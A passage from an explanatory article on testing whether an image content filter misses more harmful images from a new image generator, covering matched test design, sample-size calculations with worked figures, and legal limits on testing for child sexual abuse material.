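4. Have several people label every image for content and severity, in random order, without seeing its source or the filter's verdict. Keep disputed images and report them separately.
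5. Run the filter unchanged, at the threshold it uses in the product. Save the scores as well as the verdicts.
6. Report recall and false alarms with confidence intervals for each source and kind of harm. Compare recall on scenes where people judged all three versions equally harmful.

The severity labels in step 4 are essential because, without them, a developer could mistake less bloody images for evidence that the generator had weakened the filter. Milder content may similarly explain why OpenAI's Moderation API flagged so few of FLUX's sexual images.

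The table shows how a developer might interpret some invented recall figures.

| Photographs | Old generator | New generator | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | Something about the new generator's images weakens the filter |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | Both generators' images are harder than photographs |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | The filter is equally weak on all three |

In the first case, the developer could pass the photographs through the new generator's autoencoder, if it has one, and test the filter on the resulting copies. If recall also fell to 80%, the autoencoder's traces would be a likely cause. If it stayed at 90%, the cause would more likely be style, layout or another part of the generator.

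The saved scores show whether a new threshold would be enough. If not, the developer can train the filter on labelled images from the new generator, then repeat the test with fresh scenes. The new test should again include photographs and the old generator's images if the filter will still have to classify them.

The developer should repeat the test at each release, because a filter that works on one new generator may not work on the next. A matched test does not measure how much harmful content reaches users, because that also depends on what they request. To measure that, the developer needs a random sample of the product's real outputs, including images the filter passed.

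### How many images does the test need?

Suppose the filter's recall was p₁ on the old generator and is p₂ on the new one. If the two sets of images are independent, the approximate number of harmful images needed from each generator is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, or 1.28 for a 90% chance. For a fall from 90% to 80%, with an 80% chance of detection, the calculation is

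n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 197.

The developer therefore needs about 200 harmful images from each generator. The number grows as the original recall gets closer to 50%.

| Fall in recall | Images per generator, 80% chance of detection | Images per generator, 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 138 | 184 |
| 90% to 80% | 197 | 263 |
| 80% to 70% | 291 | 389 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 515 |

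If the filter catches 180 of 200 images from the old generator, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 85% to 93%. If it catches 160 of 200 from the new one, the interval is about 74% to 85%. The estimated drop in recall is 10 points, but the true drop could plausibly be from 3 to 17 points.

Matching can reduce the number of images needed, because only scenes where the filter's verdicts on the two versions differ provide evidence of a change. Suppose the filter catches the old version and misses the new one in 12% of scenes, and does the reverse in 2%. Recall again falls by 10 points, but about 108 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the verdicts on the two versions were unrelated, the developer would still need about 200 pairs.

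These numbers count only images that people have judged harmful, so the developer has to generate more. In *InGuard*, Qwen3.7-Plus classified 76.9% of HunyuanImage-2.1's images from pornographic prompts as pornographic, and 30.5% of FLUX.2-klein's. At those rates, getting 200 harmful images would take about 260 prompts for the first generator and 656 for the second. A matched test needs even more prompts, because both versions of a scene have to be harmful.

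Generating several images from each prompt is a cheap way to get more, but images of the same scene are not independent. If each scene provides m harmful images and the correlation between verdicts on the same scene is ρ, the developer has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten images per scene and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the test would need about 730 images instead of 197. Adding new scenes is therefore usually more useful than generating more images of old ones.

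The developer also needs enough images for each kind of harm, since good recall on nudity can hide a drop in recall on self-harm. If the developer runs six separate tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one wrongly finds a drop is about 26% even if nothing has changed, so a small drop in one category is a reason to collect more images before retraining.

Harmless images need a separate sample-size calculation. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 2% to 5% takes about 590 harmless images from each generator, because the change is only three percentage points.

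### Material that developers cannot ordinarily produce

Developers ordinarily cannot run this test for child sexual abuse material. Making or possessing such images is a crime in many countries, and doing so to test a filter is not generally lawful either. UK law also covers generated images that look like photographs. Qu and colleagues state that UnsafeBench contains no images that are illegal to view or own.

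In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether models can produce this material. Even with this permission, testers would need a labelled set of images to measure a filter's recall at each release, so they would have to store the images securely or generate and label them again each time.

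Without authorisation, a developer can test only parts of the task, such as whether a filter recognises nudity in lawful images of adults and whether an age classifier recognises children in ordinary pictures. Good results on both tests would not establish recall on the prohibited combination, because the generator might depict age ambiguously or the two classifiers might fail on the same images. Matching uploads against a database of known abuse images does not solve the problem either, because a newly generated image will not be in it.

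OpenAI's published results for its classifier of this material do not show whether abuse is harder to recognise in generated images. An authorised body could publish recall and false-alarm rates for each generator, with confidence intervals, without releasing the images.
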